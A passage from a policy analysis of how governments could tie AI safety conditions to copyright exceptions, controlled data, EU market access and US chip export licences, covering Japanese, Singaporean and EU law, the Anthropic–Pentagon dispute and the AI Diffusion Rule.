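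Courts have not yet settled how far the proviso goes. In 2025 the newspaper group Yomiuri sued Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search service, in the Tokyo District Court, and the Asahi and Nikkei newspapers filed a joint suit against it there. The newspapers allege that the service used paywalled articles and ignored robots.txt, a file in which a website tells automated programs which pages not to visit. The cases were still pending in September 2026. A robots.txt restriction does not by itself prevent a developer from relying on Article 30-4, but ignoring it could count against the developer if the site's owner uses it to protect a database that the owner sells.

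In August 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office published a voluntary code of principles for companies that offer generative AI to the public. Companies that accept it disclose information about their models and training data, and answer copyright owners who are preparing to sue and ask whether their works are in the data. A company can decline to follow any principle if it explains why, and the code carries no penalty. The government's AI Guidelines for Business cover safety and security, but they are also voluntary, and departing from them does not affect a company's right to copy.

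### Singapore's five conditions

Singapore's exception came into force on 21 November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. Section 243 of its Copyright Act 2021 defines "computational data analysis" to include using a work as an example to improve a computer program, such as using pictures to train a program to recognise images. Section 244 permits copying for this purpose under five conditions. LawPlayer's *Copying or communicating for computational data analysis*, a copy of the official text, lists them.

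- The developer makes the copy for computational data analysis, or to prepare the work for it.
- It does not use the copy for anything else.
- It passes the copy to others only so that they can verify its results or take part in related research or study.
- It has lawful access to the work, which it would not have if it got round a paywall.
- The source is not itself an infringing copy. There is an exception for a developer that doesn't know this, but if the copy came from a flagrantly infringing website, the developer must also have had no reasonable way of knowing that. The government can also prescribe purposes for which people may use infringing copies.

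Singapore's exception applies to both foreign and Singaporean works, but only to copying done in Singapore, according to the Singapore Academy of Law (2026), which reviewed the law that January after a discussion with developers and copyright owners. The exception does not cover infringing material that a model later produces, and the academy thinks a developer sued in another country probably could not use it as a defence.

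Two further sections stop copyright owners from using contracts to avoid the exception. Section 187 makes a contract term void to the extent that it excludes or restricts the exception, directly or indirectly. If a picture library lets customers make copies only for non-commercial analysis, the academy thinks the restriction to non-commercial use would fail. Section 188 cancels a contract's choice of another country's law if that law would restrict the exception and the owner imposed the clause mainly for that reason, or if the other party is a consumer who lives in Singapore and made the contract there.

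Copyright owners dislike these rules. Stephens, in *Singapore Inhibits Rightsholders Ability to Use Contracts*, complains that they prevent owners from stopping AI developers who use their content for profit without a licence. The minister who introduced the law told parliament that the exception might be worth little or nothing if contracts could change it. Owners can still put works behind a paywall.

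Neither side seems to have considered that section 187 could also stop data owners from practising input conditionality themselves. Suppose a newspaper sells access to its archive on the condition that customers train models on the articles only if an outside laboratory tests those models. In Singapore that condition would probably be void, because it restricts copying that the Act permits. The newspaper would have a better chance of enforcing the condition in Japan, where a developer can be liable for breaking contractual limits on copying even if Article 30-4 protects it from a copyright claim.

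### No condition on safety

The two laws differ in several ways, but not on safety.

| Feature | Japan, Article 30-4 | Singapore, section 244 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can use it | Anyone, commercially or not | Anyone, commercially or not |
| Opt-out for owners | None | None, and contract terms that restrict it are void |
| Lawful access to the work | Not required | Required |
| Pirated sources | Not excluded, but knowing use adds legal risk | Excluded, with exceptions |
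| Passing copies on | Allowed for non-enjoyment purposes | Only for verification or joint research |
| Unreasonable harm to the owner | Ends the permission | No separate test |
| Safety of the model | No condition | No condition |

Every condition in these exceptions concerns where the copy came from, what the developer does with it, who else receives it, or what the copyright owner loses. A developer could meet all of them, train a model that helps people make weapons, and release it without testing it, even by publishing the weights.

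Singapore's Ministry of Law and Intellectual Property Office held a consultation on AI from 26 August to 22 October 2026. *Public Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Singapore's Intellectual Property Regime* (2026) describes the conditions in section 244 as exhaustive and confirms that the exception covers generative AI and commercial training. Its questions on training concern clarity, lawful access and voluntary technical measures. The government thinks technical safeguards should not become legally binding, because technology changes faster than legislation can.

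The exceptions help with safety work. In Japan the same rules apply to pre-training and safety testing, and the Academy of Law suggests that Singapore's exception could cover work to stop a model from repeating its training data. Withdrawing the exception from a careless developer could therefore make some of its safety tests illegal. A safety condition in copyright law would need an exemption for testing, like the nuclear suppliers' exemption for reactor safety.

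### Drafting a sixth condition

In Japan, guidance alone could not introduce a safety condition. The proviso protects the copyright owner, and an untested model that endangers the public does not harm the owner's interests in particular. Parliament would have to amend Article 30-4. Singapore's list would be simpler to extend. A sixth condition in section 244(2) might read:

> (f) if X uses the copy to train a model with more than 10^24 operations, X holds a safety certificate for as long as X keeps the copy.

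The Act calls whoever makes the copy "X". The threshold comes from Trager and colleagues' certification scheme. A regulator would certify developers that agree to outside testing and incident reporting, and would withdraw the certificate if they broke the agreement. The clause refers to a certificate so that a copyright judge would only need to check whether the developer held one, not decide whether the tests were adequate.

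Suppose a company copies two million articles onto servers in Singapore and trains a large model without a certificate. As the Academy of Law explains, failing a condition in section 244 is not an offence and does not give anyone a claim. It only means that the exception no longer covers the copying. An owner of some of the articles would have to discover the copying, sue, and show that it took place in Singapore without a licence. The company could not rely on the exception because it had no certificate, but it could still argue fair use, which Singaporean law also recognises. If that failed, the court could award damages or order the company to stop.

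Copyright owners, rather than the safety regulator, would enforce the condition. This has some advantages, because owners are numerous, have a financial reason to sue, and could easily prove that a developer lacked a certificate if the regulator published a list of certified developers. Proving that copying took place would be harder, but a rule like the one in Japan's new code, which asks companies to tell owners whether their works are in the training data, would help.

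But the owners' interests differ from the public's. An owner who discovers the breach can sell the company a licence, which makes the copying legal even though nobody has tested the model. A company with enough money could license everything important in advance and never need the exception. Damages would also depend on the owner's loss, not on how dangerous the model was. If the company should have paid $200 to use a photograph, a skipped test for biological weapons is unlikely to make a court award much more.

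The penalty could also be too harsh. If the regulator withdrew a certificate over one late incident report, every owner whose work was in the dataset could sue. A regulator that foresaw this might hesitate to withdraw certificates at all, which would lower p, the chance that the holder catches and punishes a breach.

The sanction would also affect the data more than the model. Under section 244(3), storing a work counts as copying it, so a company that lost its certificate would have to delete its dataset or risk being sued for keeping it. It could probably keep the model. Chambers reports that, unless a trained model is very likely to produce infringing material, Japanese courts would not ordinarily order its developer to delete it, because the weights are not usually a copy of the works. In Singapore, the academy doubts that even the tokenised data is a copyright work.

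The academy considered and rejected a different kind of safeguard, meant to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works. It argued that owners can already sue over infringing output, that new requirements could burden smaller developers, and that technology would make the rules outdated. The last two objections also apply to a safety condition, though a threshold of 10^24 operations would spare small developers, and a certificate lets the regulator update its tests without amending the Act. The first applies less well, because a court can compensate an author for a copied chapter but can do little after a catastrophe.

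A simpler objection is that a state which creates a regulator to issue certificates can also require developers to hold them and fine those that don't. That would be ordinary regulation, like the laws in California and New York, and would cover the same companies in the same territory. The copyright clause would add only a second penalty, enforced by copyright holders, who have other aims.

### Offering wider access as a reward

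A government could instead offer certified developers more than the exception gives everyone. Singapore's law already provides a way to do this. Section 435 of the *Copyright Act 2021* (WIPO Lex, 2021) lets the minister make exceptions to the ban on bypassing paywalls and other access controls, where the ban hampers an otherwise lawful use. The minister can limit such an exception to a purpose and a class of persons, and that class could be developers with a safety certificate. They would gain legal access to material that their competitors had to pay for, without parliament having to amend the Act. The minister would also need to check that the exception did not conflict with the law against unauthorised access to computers.

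A less provocative option is for the government to use its power to prescribe purposes for which people may use infringing copies. It could prescribe safety testing, so that a laboratory could lawfully check whether a model had memorised pirated books.

Any exception for getting round paywalls would meet resistance from the United States. SIIA (2024), an American trade association for software and information companies, objected to a proposed Singaporean exemption that would have let people "unlock" works for computational data analysis. It argued that the trade agreement between the two countries allows only narrow, targeted exceptions to the protection of access controls. Singapore's current exceptions to that protection do not cover computational data analysis, and its government now assures owners that they can rely on paywalls and charge for access.

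Copyright treaties also limit exceptions. Article 9(2) of the Berne Convention, which covers copying, lets countries make exceptions to authors' rights in certain special cases, if the exceptions do not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. Article 13 of TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, extends this three-step test to copyright in general. In 2000, a WTO panel applied the test and found that an American exemption, which let many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying, was too wide.

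These treaties limit how generous an exception can be, but do not require any country to have one for data mining. A safety condition makes an exception narrower, so it should raise no difficulty under the three-step test. It should also comply with the rule that foreign copyright owners get the same protection as local ones, because it applies to developers and treats all owners alike. The treaties become a problem only when a country rewards certified developers with a broader exception. Letting them copy paid-for databases, for example, would damage the normal market for those databases and could fail the test, however safe the developers were.

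### Whether the threat would move a developer

The bigger weakness is that a developer can train somewhere else. In the earlier example, an exception saves the developer $50 million in licensing costs. If Singapore added a safety condition, the developer could rent servers in Japan, where the exception is wider. Suppose the move costs $5 million. Then V − S, the value of access less the value of the best substitute, is $5 million. If the developer thinks it has an even chance of being caught, it will accept the condition only if compliance costs less than $2.5 million. In the earlier example, outside testing and delayed releases cost $300 million, 120 times as much.

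Japan and Singapore could adopt safety conditions together, so that a developer could not avoid one country's conditions by training in the other. The developer could still train in the United States, where fair use has so far tended to favour developers, according to the Singaporean government's summary. The EU allows data mining unless owners opt out, and Australia has declined to create an exception for AI training. A coalition would therefore need the United States, which has its own laws on AI safety and less reason to work through copyright.

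The condition would have more effect on developers that can't easily move, such as a company whose staff, servers and customers are all in Singapore. Few such companies train models using more than 10^24 operations. A lower threshold would cover more of them, but most of the added models would be less dangerous.

Neither government seems likely to make the threat anyway. In its official AI plan, Japan aims to become "the most AI-friendly country in the world", and Singapore introduced its exception partly to help its AI industry grow. Each would lose investment if it narrowed its exception, and most of any safety benefit would go to other countries. A sudden change would also hurt developers that had built data centres relying on the old terms, as the American law of 1978 hurt India.

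### Data that a state can withhold

Some valuable data has never been online. Health services, statistical offices and research agencies hold medical records, genetic sequences and survey answers on their own computers, and decide who sees them. A developer that is refused access cannot download the records in another country. Such data is much more like a chip than a web page, because its holder can withhold it.

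The US National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, keeps genetic data from research volunteers in controlled databases. To get access, a researcher describes a project, a committee at the agency reviews it, and the researcher's institution agrees to terms on security and use. In April 2025 the agency barred institutions in China, Russia and four other countries from these databases.

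The NIH also issued a notice in 2025 on generative models trained on controlled genetic data. The agency is concerned that a model can memorise records and reveal them to its users, so it restricts the model much as it restricts the records. Researchers may not share the model outside the approved project or keep it after the project ends.

This is a working example of a data holder setting terms for how people handle a model. It is a security demand, because it aims to prevent a leak of personal information, and a model that met it could still be dangerous in other ways. The agreement could also include a safety demand. For example, an institution could promise that an outside laboratory would test the model for its ability to help design a pathogen before anyone else used it.

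The agency has leverage over these institutions. Large sets of genomes linked to health records are expensive and take years to build, so V − S is high for a researcher who needs them. Most of the institutions also depend on the agency for grants, and a breach by one laboratory can cause trouble for the whole university. The agency is less able to detect misuse, because it relies largely on the institution to report it once researchers have downloaded the records. It also cannot take back what they copied.

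Holders can avoid this problem by keeping the data on their own systems. In some programmes, including the NIH's All of Us study, researchers log in to the holder's system and analyse the records there. If a developer trains a model inside such a system, the holder has the same continuing control as a cloud provider and can refuse to release the weights until the tests are complete. The developer could hardly skip a test without the holder noticing, but it could still test carelessly.

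This leverage covers only part of AI development. A company that builds a chatbot does not need genetic records, so the threat to withhold them would not change how it tests its models. The threat would affect only developers of medical and biological models. Even for these models, the data most relevant to making a dangerous virus is the genetic code of viruses, and researchers have put much of that in open databases. Withholding health data also delays medical research, and a government would have to weigh that delay against the extra safety.

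Japan may soon have a similar opportunity with data that companies hold. At present, a developer that matches personal data from several companies to train a model needs the consent of everyone in the records. An amendment passed in July 2026 will remove the need for consent when the data is used only to produce statistical information, which includes some AI development. The amendment takes effect within two years of its promulgation, and the exemption applies only if the companies meet certain conditions. A duty to test the model would be harder to avoid as one of those conditions than as part of Article 30-4, because the records are in private systems and a developer can't collect them from a server abroad.

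## Moving training abroad, and market access as the reply

A developer can avoid a condition in one country's copyright law by training in another, because each country's law covers only what happens on its own territory. The EU has responded by setting conditions on selling the finished model in Europe, wherever the developer trained it. Lawyers dispute whether the EU can do this for copyright, but the legal basis for requiring a safety test this way is much stronger.

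### Whose law applies to a training run

Lawyers call this limit territoriality. Poesen explains in *Which Country’s Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI* that an EU court applies the law of the country whose protection the copyright owner claims. This follows from Article 8(1) of the Rome II Regulation, the EU's rules on which country's law governs claims outside contracts. The chosen law protects the owner only against copying within that country.

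Suppose a company copies a French photographer's pictures onto servers in Japan, trains an image model there and sells it in France. A court applying French law would find no copying in France, and the copying is probably legal under Japanese law. In the EU, she could stop companies from mining her website by posting a notice that reserves her rights, but Japan's exception has no such opt-out. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) uses a similar example from the legal scholar Alexander Peukert and adds that a European court might not accept the case at all. When an Austrian photographer sued a German website in an earlier case, the Austrian court could award damages only for harm suffered in Austria.

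Copyright law treats each act of copying separately, so a company can't escape EU law by moving only the training abroad. If it downloads web pages to a server in Germany, cleans them in Ireland and trains on them in Japan, it has made copies in three countries. It would have to move the downloading and cleaning out of the EU too. Even then, the location of some copies may be unclear, because many websites keep duplicates of their pages on servers around the world to load faster.

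Rättzén (2024), in *Location Is All You Need*, argues that datasets and computation can easily move almost anywhere, and that copyright protection would become worthless if developers trained in permissive countries and sold in strict ones. He calls this a loophole in the international copyright system. By late 2024, however, he had not seen any developer relocate for this reason. That is weak evidence that developers would stay put under stricter rules, because most leading ones already train in the United States, where fair use may protect them, and so had little reason to move. OpenAI did warn the US patent office that copyright barriers could drive innovation to a country with looser rules.

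A safety condition attached to copying would have the same loophole. Singapore's exception covers only copying done in Singapore, so a Singaporean safety certificate would benefit only companies that copy there. A company that moved its copying abroad to avoid outside tests would lose nothing in its other markets.

### A model trained abroad in an English court

The loophole of training abroad came up in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, accused Stability AI, a London company, of using millions of its pictures without permission to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Stability replied that any training on them had taken place outside the United Kingdom. During the 2025 trial, Getty dropped its training claim because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the country.

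Getty continued with a claim about the model itself. British law forbids importing an infringing copy, and treats an imported article as infringing if making it in the United Kingdom would have broken copyright. This rule applies domestic standards to foreign production, so it could have closed the loophole of training abroad. In November 2025 the High Court accepted that an "article" could be intangible, such as a model stored online. But it ruled that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights do not store or reproduce Getty's pictures.

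*Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, previews a November 2026 hearing at which Getty would ask the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable. If Getty won, a developer could no longer avoid British copyright law simply by training elsewhere and supplying the model to British users. The appeal cannot settle whether training in the United Kingdom is legal, because Getty dropped that part of its case.

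Patent law deals with foreign production more directly. Patent treaties extend protection to products made by a patented process, so if a company has a German patent on a process for making a drug, a rival cannot use that process in a country where it isn't patented and then sell the pills in Germany. Rättzén suggests revising the copyright treaties along similar lines, so that a country could act against a model because of how its developer made it.

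Like electronics made with CFCs, a finished model carries little trace of how it was made, and inspecting it rarely reveals which pictures it learned from or which tests its developer skipped. Patent treaties partly solve a similar problem by letting a court require the seller of a new product to prove that it used a process different from the patented one. A rule on AI could likewise put the burden of proof on developers by barring a model from the market unless its developer documents the training and testing.

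The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on training. Its first case about generative AI began when Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026, in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the judges not to answer the questions on training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. According to the press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), he nevertheless thinks the exception for text and data mining generally allows companies to train language models on protected works. His opinion does not bind the court, and if the judges follow his advice, they will leave the legality of training for a later case.

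For articles that a chatbot fetches while answering a question, by contrast, Szpunar concludes that EU law can regulate the use without breaching territoriality. This use can infringe a publisher's rights if, for example, the chatbot gets round a paywall or its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that users no longer need the original. EU law could therefore still apply to a developer that trains its model in Japan but serves customers in France. For this reason, Rättzén asks whether regulators should concentrate on what models produce. For safety, that would mean testing the product offered to local users. Such tests would catch a model that gives dangerous answers, but not the theft of a model before release.

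### The EU's condition on selling

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Article 53(1)(c) requires such a company to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including honoring copyright owners' opt-outs. According to Recital 106, in the preamble explaining the law's aims, this duty applies wherever the copying for training took place.

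The main argument for the rule is fair competition. Without it, a company that trained in the EU would have to leave out every work whose owner had opted out, while a competitor could train on those works in Japan and sell a better model to the same customers. This would reward companies for moving training out of the EU. Supporters call the rule a "market entry requirement" and point out that European privacy law already covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU. Some also argue that requiring a copyright policy would be pointless if the policy didn't have to cover training abroad, where most leading developers train.

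Quintais objects that recitals explain a law but cannot create duties. The binding article only requires companies to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which does not cover copying in Japan, so a company that trained there legally has complied with the article. He also rejects the argument that training and selling form a single process, since EU copyright law treats copying a work and marketing a model as separate acts. The think tank that published his paper received support for the project from Meta and Google, which stand to benefit from his conclusion, though Poesen reaches the same one.

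Their reading of the text is probably right, but the problem comes from how the EU wrote this rule, so legislators could fix part of it by moving the duty from the preamble into an article. Other ways of choosing the governing law have their own loopholes. Poesen discusses applying the law of the country where the scraped website has its server, but website owners could then move their sites to countries with strict laws. If the law of the developer's home country applied, the developer could move its headquarters. Poesen prefers looking at where the copying has its effects, or letting courts weigh several connections at once.

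Rättzén thinks the EU has already extended its copyright rules abroad and worries about what will happen if other countries do the same. Brazil has signalled that it may. A developer trains one model for the whole world, so a dozen laws could apply to the same training run, some of them contradictory. Safety test requirements would cause less trouble, because several regulators could accept the same report, as aviation authorities often do with aircraft, if they first agreed on a common standard.

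The legal objection also mostly does not apply to safety requirements. Article 55 of the AI Act is binding and covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties concern the product on sale and the company selling it, so they apply wherever the model was trained.

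### The safety chapter of the Code of Practice

The AI Act states its safety duties in general terms. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that turns them into specific commitments, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show the Commission by other means that it complies with the Act.

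The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. A signatory writes a framework that sets out which risks it will look for and how much risk it will accept. It must always consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. It tests the model for these and reports the results to the EU's AI Office before release. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified ones. The signatory must report serious incidents within deadlines that range from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health. It must also protect the model's weights against at least criminal hackers and insiders, which is roughly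 the third of RAND's five security levels.

The code covers all four demands that a holder of chips could make today, and most large Western developers accepted it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025), an analysis from a Brussels think tank, names xAI as the other major absentee, although xAI signed the safety chapter. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

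xAI's partial signature fits Bruegel's view that the copyright chapter is the harder one to accept. Bruegel judged that frontier developers could easily meet the safety chapter, since they already ran regular checks and it would not raise their costs. Copyright rules, by contrast, take away training data or make it more expensive.

The inequality explains the difference. Suppose the company in the earlier example makes $2 billion of its $10 billion from customers in the EU. Outside testing and slower releases cost it $0.3 billion, so it complies if it sees at least a 15% chance of losing that market for cheating. But if leaving out every opted-out work weakened its model enough to cost it $2.5 billion worldwide, it would rather lose the $2 billion EU market, even if it were certain to be caught. Bruegel similarly predicts that developers would not retrain their models on data acceptable in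 Europe.

### What developers changed

If the safety chapter costs developers almost nothing, it may also have changed very little. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in 2024, all before the code existed. In May 2024, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish such frameworks. The code's additions are mostly procedural. Developers now report to a public authority, have deadlines for reporting incidents, and undergo outside evaluation by default rather than at their own discretion. The code also makes it harder for a company to drop its framework quietly when a competitor gets ahead. That benefit is real but hard to observe. California's law has required many of the same practices since January 2026, so even a visible improvement would be difficult to credit to the EU.

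Privacy law provides better evidence that access to European customers can change a product. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information, and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. The demands were modest, the regulator could immediately see whether OpenAI had met them, and OpenAI had a strong reason to act quickly because the service was already unavailable.

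Other companies have held products back instead.

- Google left the EU out when it released its Bard chatbot in 180 countries in May 2023, and added it two months later after discussions with the Irish privacy regulator.
- Apple announced in June 2024 that it would delay its AI features in the EU, citing competition law. They reached iPhones in the EU on 31 March 2025.
- Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its next Llama model able to handle images in the EU, because it found the rules unpredictable. Its licence for Llama 4 in 2025 withheld rights to such models from companies based there.

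None of these delays came from a safety rule, and companies have an interest in blaming regulators for late products. But the delays show that developers often respond to a market's conditions by releasing products there later or with fewer features. This protects, at most, the people in that market. If a model is dangerous because a user anywhere could ask it for help with a weapon, keeping it out of Europe does little to protect Europeans.

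A developer trains one set of weights and tests them once, so a safety test done for the EU also covers users in Brazil and India. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect": companies follow EU rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper to make than several. A provider can, however, switch a content filter on for European accounts and off for others. A holder who wants worldwide safety should therefore make access conditional on testing, incident reports and protection of the weights, and expect less from rules about how the product behaves for each user.

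The company also has to want to sell in the EU. A state laboratory that trains models for its own army does not, and a developer that publishes its weights for free earns little from European customers and can't stop anyone there from downloading them. Quintais notes that the Act largely exempts models that a company uses only for internal work or research before commercial release. A company could therefore use its most capable model internally for months, to write code or design the next model, without these duties applying. The risk assessment before training that Belfield prefers would deal with that gap, but a regulator that controls only sales has little to withhold at that stage.

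### Enforcement in late 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Act postponed the Commission's power to fine their providers until August 2026. In early December 2026 that power was about four months old. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. EU investigations of technology companies are slow. The Commission opened a case against the social network X under its online platforms law in December 2023 and imposed the first fine two years later.

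The maximum fine under the EU AI Act is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, that is $900 million. If testing properly costs it $300 million, even the maximum fine deters cheating only when the chance of paying it is above a third. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal, which would cost more. Individuals and companies cannot sue under the Act and may only complain to the AI Office, so enforcement depends on the Commission's willingness to act. Under a safety clause in copyright law, thousands of copyright owners could bring cases, though for their own reasons.

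A breach of the AI Act could still help a copyright owner in court. Quintais gives the example of a developer whose web crawler ignores an opt-out format that the Code of Practice recognises. A national judge might take this as proof that the developer failed to respect the owner's reservation, in which case the exception would no longer cover its copying. This argument works only for copying within the EU.

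Banning a leading model would hurt the EU itself. Bruegel argues that the EU's copyright regime can survive only if the EU keeps out models trained under looser rules, which would deprive Europeans of the best AI. If American courts accept training as fair use, Bruegel expects that the EU will have to adopt similar rules or, in the extreme, drop out of AI altogether. European businesses that build on American models would lobby against a ban. The United States might also retaliate. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Members of the ozone treaty protected their own manufacturers when they barred foreign refrigerators, but the EU has few AI developers that could replace the ones it shut out.

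Bruegel thinks the Commission has already softened the copyright rules for these reasons. Companies need only list the most relevant websites in their published summaries of training data, and the rules' vague wording leaves the AI Office plenty of discretion. Discretion could also weaken the safety chapter, where the AI Office must judge whether a company's evaluations were good enough.

A partial ban would be easier to threaten than a full one because it would harm Europe less. The Commission could require a company to delay a single release until the outside evaluators had finished, and European customers would keep the company's previous model in the meantime. The delay would still hurt the company, because competitors would be selling newer models. Releases are only weeks apart, so even a short delay could matter.

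### A buyer that wanted fewer limits

Governments also influence developers by buying their products, and a government buyer may want fewer safeguards. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose.

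In February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic a deadline to accept the Defense Department's terms. If it refused, he threatened to end its contract, label it a supply-chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk label, which is meant for suppliers that an enemy could use to sabotage military systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

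Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

The department argued that elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces use a tool, not the company that makes it. Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law has not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. Even if the department is right about who should decide, its method is dangerous because Anthropic and its competitors learned that a large buyer might punish a developer for keeping limits on use that it set for safety reasons.

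The bargaining model explains the refusal fairly well. The contract was worth at most $200 million over its whole term, less than 2% of Anthropic's annual sales, which were running at about $14 billion. Giving way would have meant abandoning a principle and damaging the company's reputation with employees and other customers. Hegseth then threatened much more than the contract. The label could force defence contractors, many of them also ordinary business customers, to stop using Claude in their military work. The department had three other suppliers under contract, which made the threat easier to carry out.

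Governments can attach almost any condition to what they buy. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of ideological neutrality, which are unrelated to safety or security. Agencies could just as easily buy only from developers that publish their test results. But government contracts are a small share of the largest developers' revenue, so agencies would have more influence over specialised firms that depend on those contracts.

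The dispute matters for chips because the US government also controls chip exports. If it made those exports conditional on safeguards, it could be asking foreign developers to keep limits that its own defence department was pressing American developers to remove. Foreign governments would notice the inconsistency, and a later administration could reverse the terms of a licence as easily as the government ended a contract.

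## Conditions attached to AI chip exports

The US government has far more control over AI chips than over a developer's sales to federal agencies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses chip exports. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls also cover goods made abroad with US technology, including the AI chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The bureau can attach terms to each licence, and since 2022 it has set many conditions for buyers through its rules and deals, but it has not required them to develop AI safely.

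### From refusal to terms

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Chinese buyers had little hope of a licence for the best chips, and the rules offered them no conditions they could meet in return for access. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) expanded these rules a year later and required licences for exports to more countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, because American officials worried that Chinese institutions were renting chips abroad or building data centres through shell companies. The US government did not want to cut off the Gulf states, so it had to decide what conditions to set for them.

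The U.S. government began with a 2024 deal in which G42 gave up its Chinese investments and Huawei equipment. Officials then looked for standard terms to replace such slow, country-by-country deals (Winter-Levy 2025, *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread*).

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies kept almost unrestricted access to American chips, while China and other adversaries remained cut off. All other countries, including India and almost two dozen NATO members, went into a middle tier. Each middle-tier country could import about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or twice as many if its government reached an agreement with the United States.

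A company could avoid the cap by getting the bureau's advance approval as a validated end user. The big American cloud providers could get a single approval for most of the world. In return, they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, no more than a quarter outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country, such as India.

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out 19 conditions for approved companies. Server rooms could not have windows. An accredited outside firm had to certify the data centre's security every year, and the company had to count its chips for the bureau every six months. The company also had to stop depending on Chinese AI chips and network equipment, and could not help anyone use its chips for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

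The rule also controlled model weights for the first time, covering closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. No model met that threshold when the rule came out. Operators had to store such weights on dedicated machines and calculate how fast data could leave through each connection. If a thief could extract the whole model through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that connection to a few reviewed functions. For one terabyte of weights, this would have applied to any connection able to send more than about 63 kilobytes a second.

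The rule had all five parts of input conditionality, with the loss of approved status as the penalty. It came closer than any other chip policy to the schemes that Belfield and Trager and colleagues propose. But its conditions covered who could access the chips and the models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified them partly by the danger that AI could help non-experts build chemical or biological weapons, yet an approved company did not have to test whether its own models gave such help. The conditions also exempted the deliberate publication of weights, so a company could protect a model from theft and then publish its weights online.

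Some American companies strongly opposed the rule. Oracle called it the most destructive ever to hit the US technology industry, and opponents argued that middle-tier countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. The Biden administration replied that China could not yet export many AI chips, since it was still smuggling and stockpiling Western ones for its own use. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that one aim was to make other countries dependent on American infrastructure before China could offer an alternative. In terms of the inequality, the rule was meant to exploit V − S while it was still large.

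The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, just before most of its requirements were due to take effect. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* reports that the bureau also warned exporters that they could need a licence if they knew their chips would be used to train AI models. The bureau did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, so for 18 months companies had a published rule that nobody enforced and no clear replacement. A buyer that had spent money in early 2025 on preparing for approval got nothing for it. This raises later buyers' estimates of q, the chance that complying will not secure the supply.

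### Deals in the Gulf and sales to China

The new administration went back to bargaining with individual countries. In May 2025 it announced an AI partnership with the UAE. The UAE promised to finance American data centres at least as large as those it built at home and to protect American technology against diversion. That November, the Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that it had authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips, on condition that both met "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

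It did not spell those requirements out. In its memo *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, raises the idea of publicising them as part of a clear roadmap for Gulf exports. Secrecy weakens both scrutiny and leverage. Punishing one buyer is more useful to the holder when other buyers learn from it, and they cannot learn much from a penalty for breaking terms they have never seen.

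In August 2025 NVIDIA and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain weaker chips, such as NVIDIA's H20, as a condition of selling them in China. In December President Trump said that NVIDIA could also sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the government received 25%.

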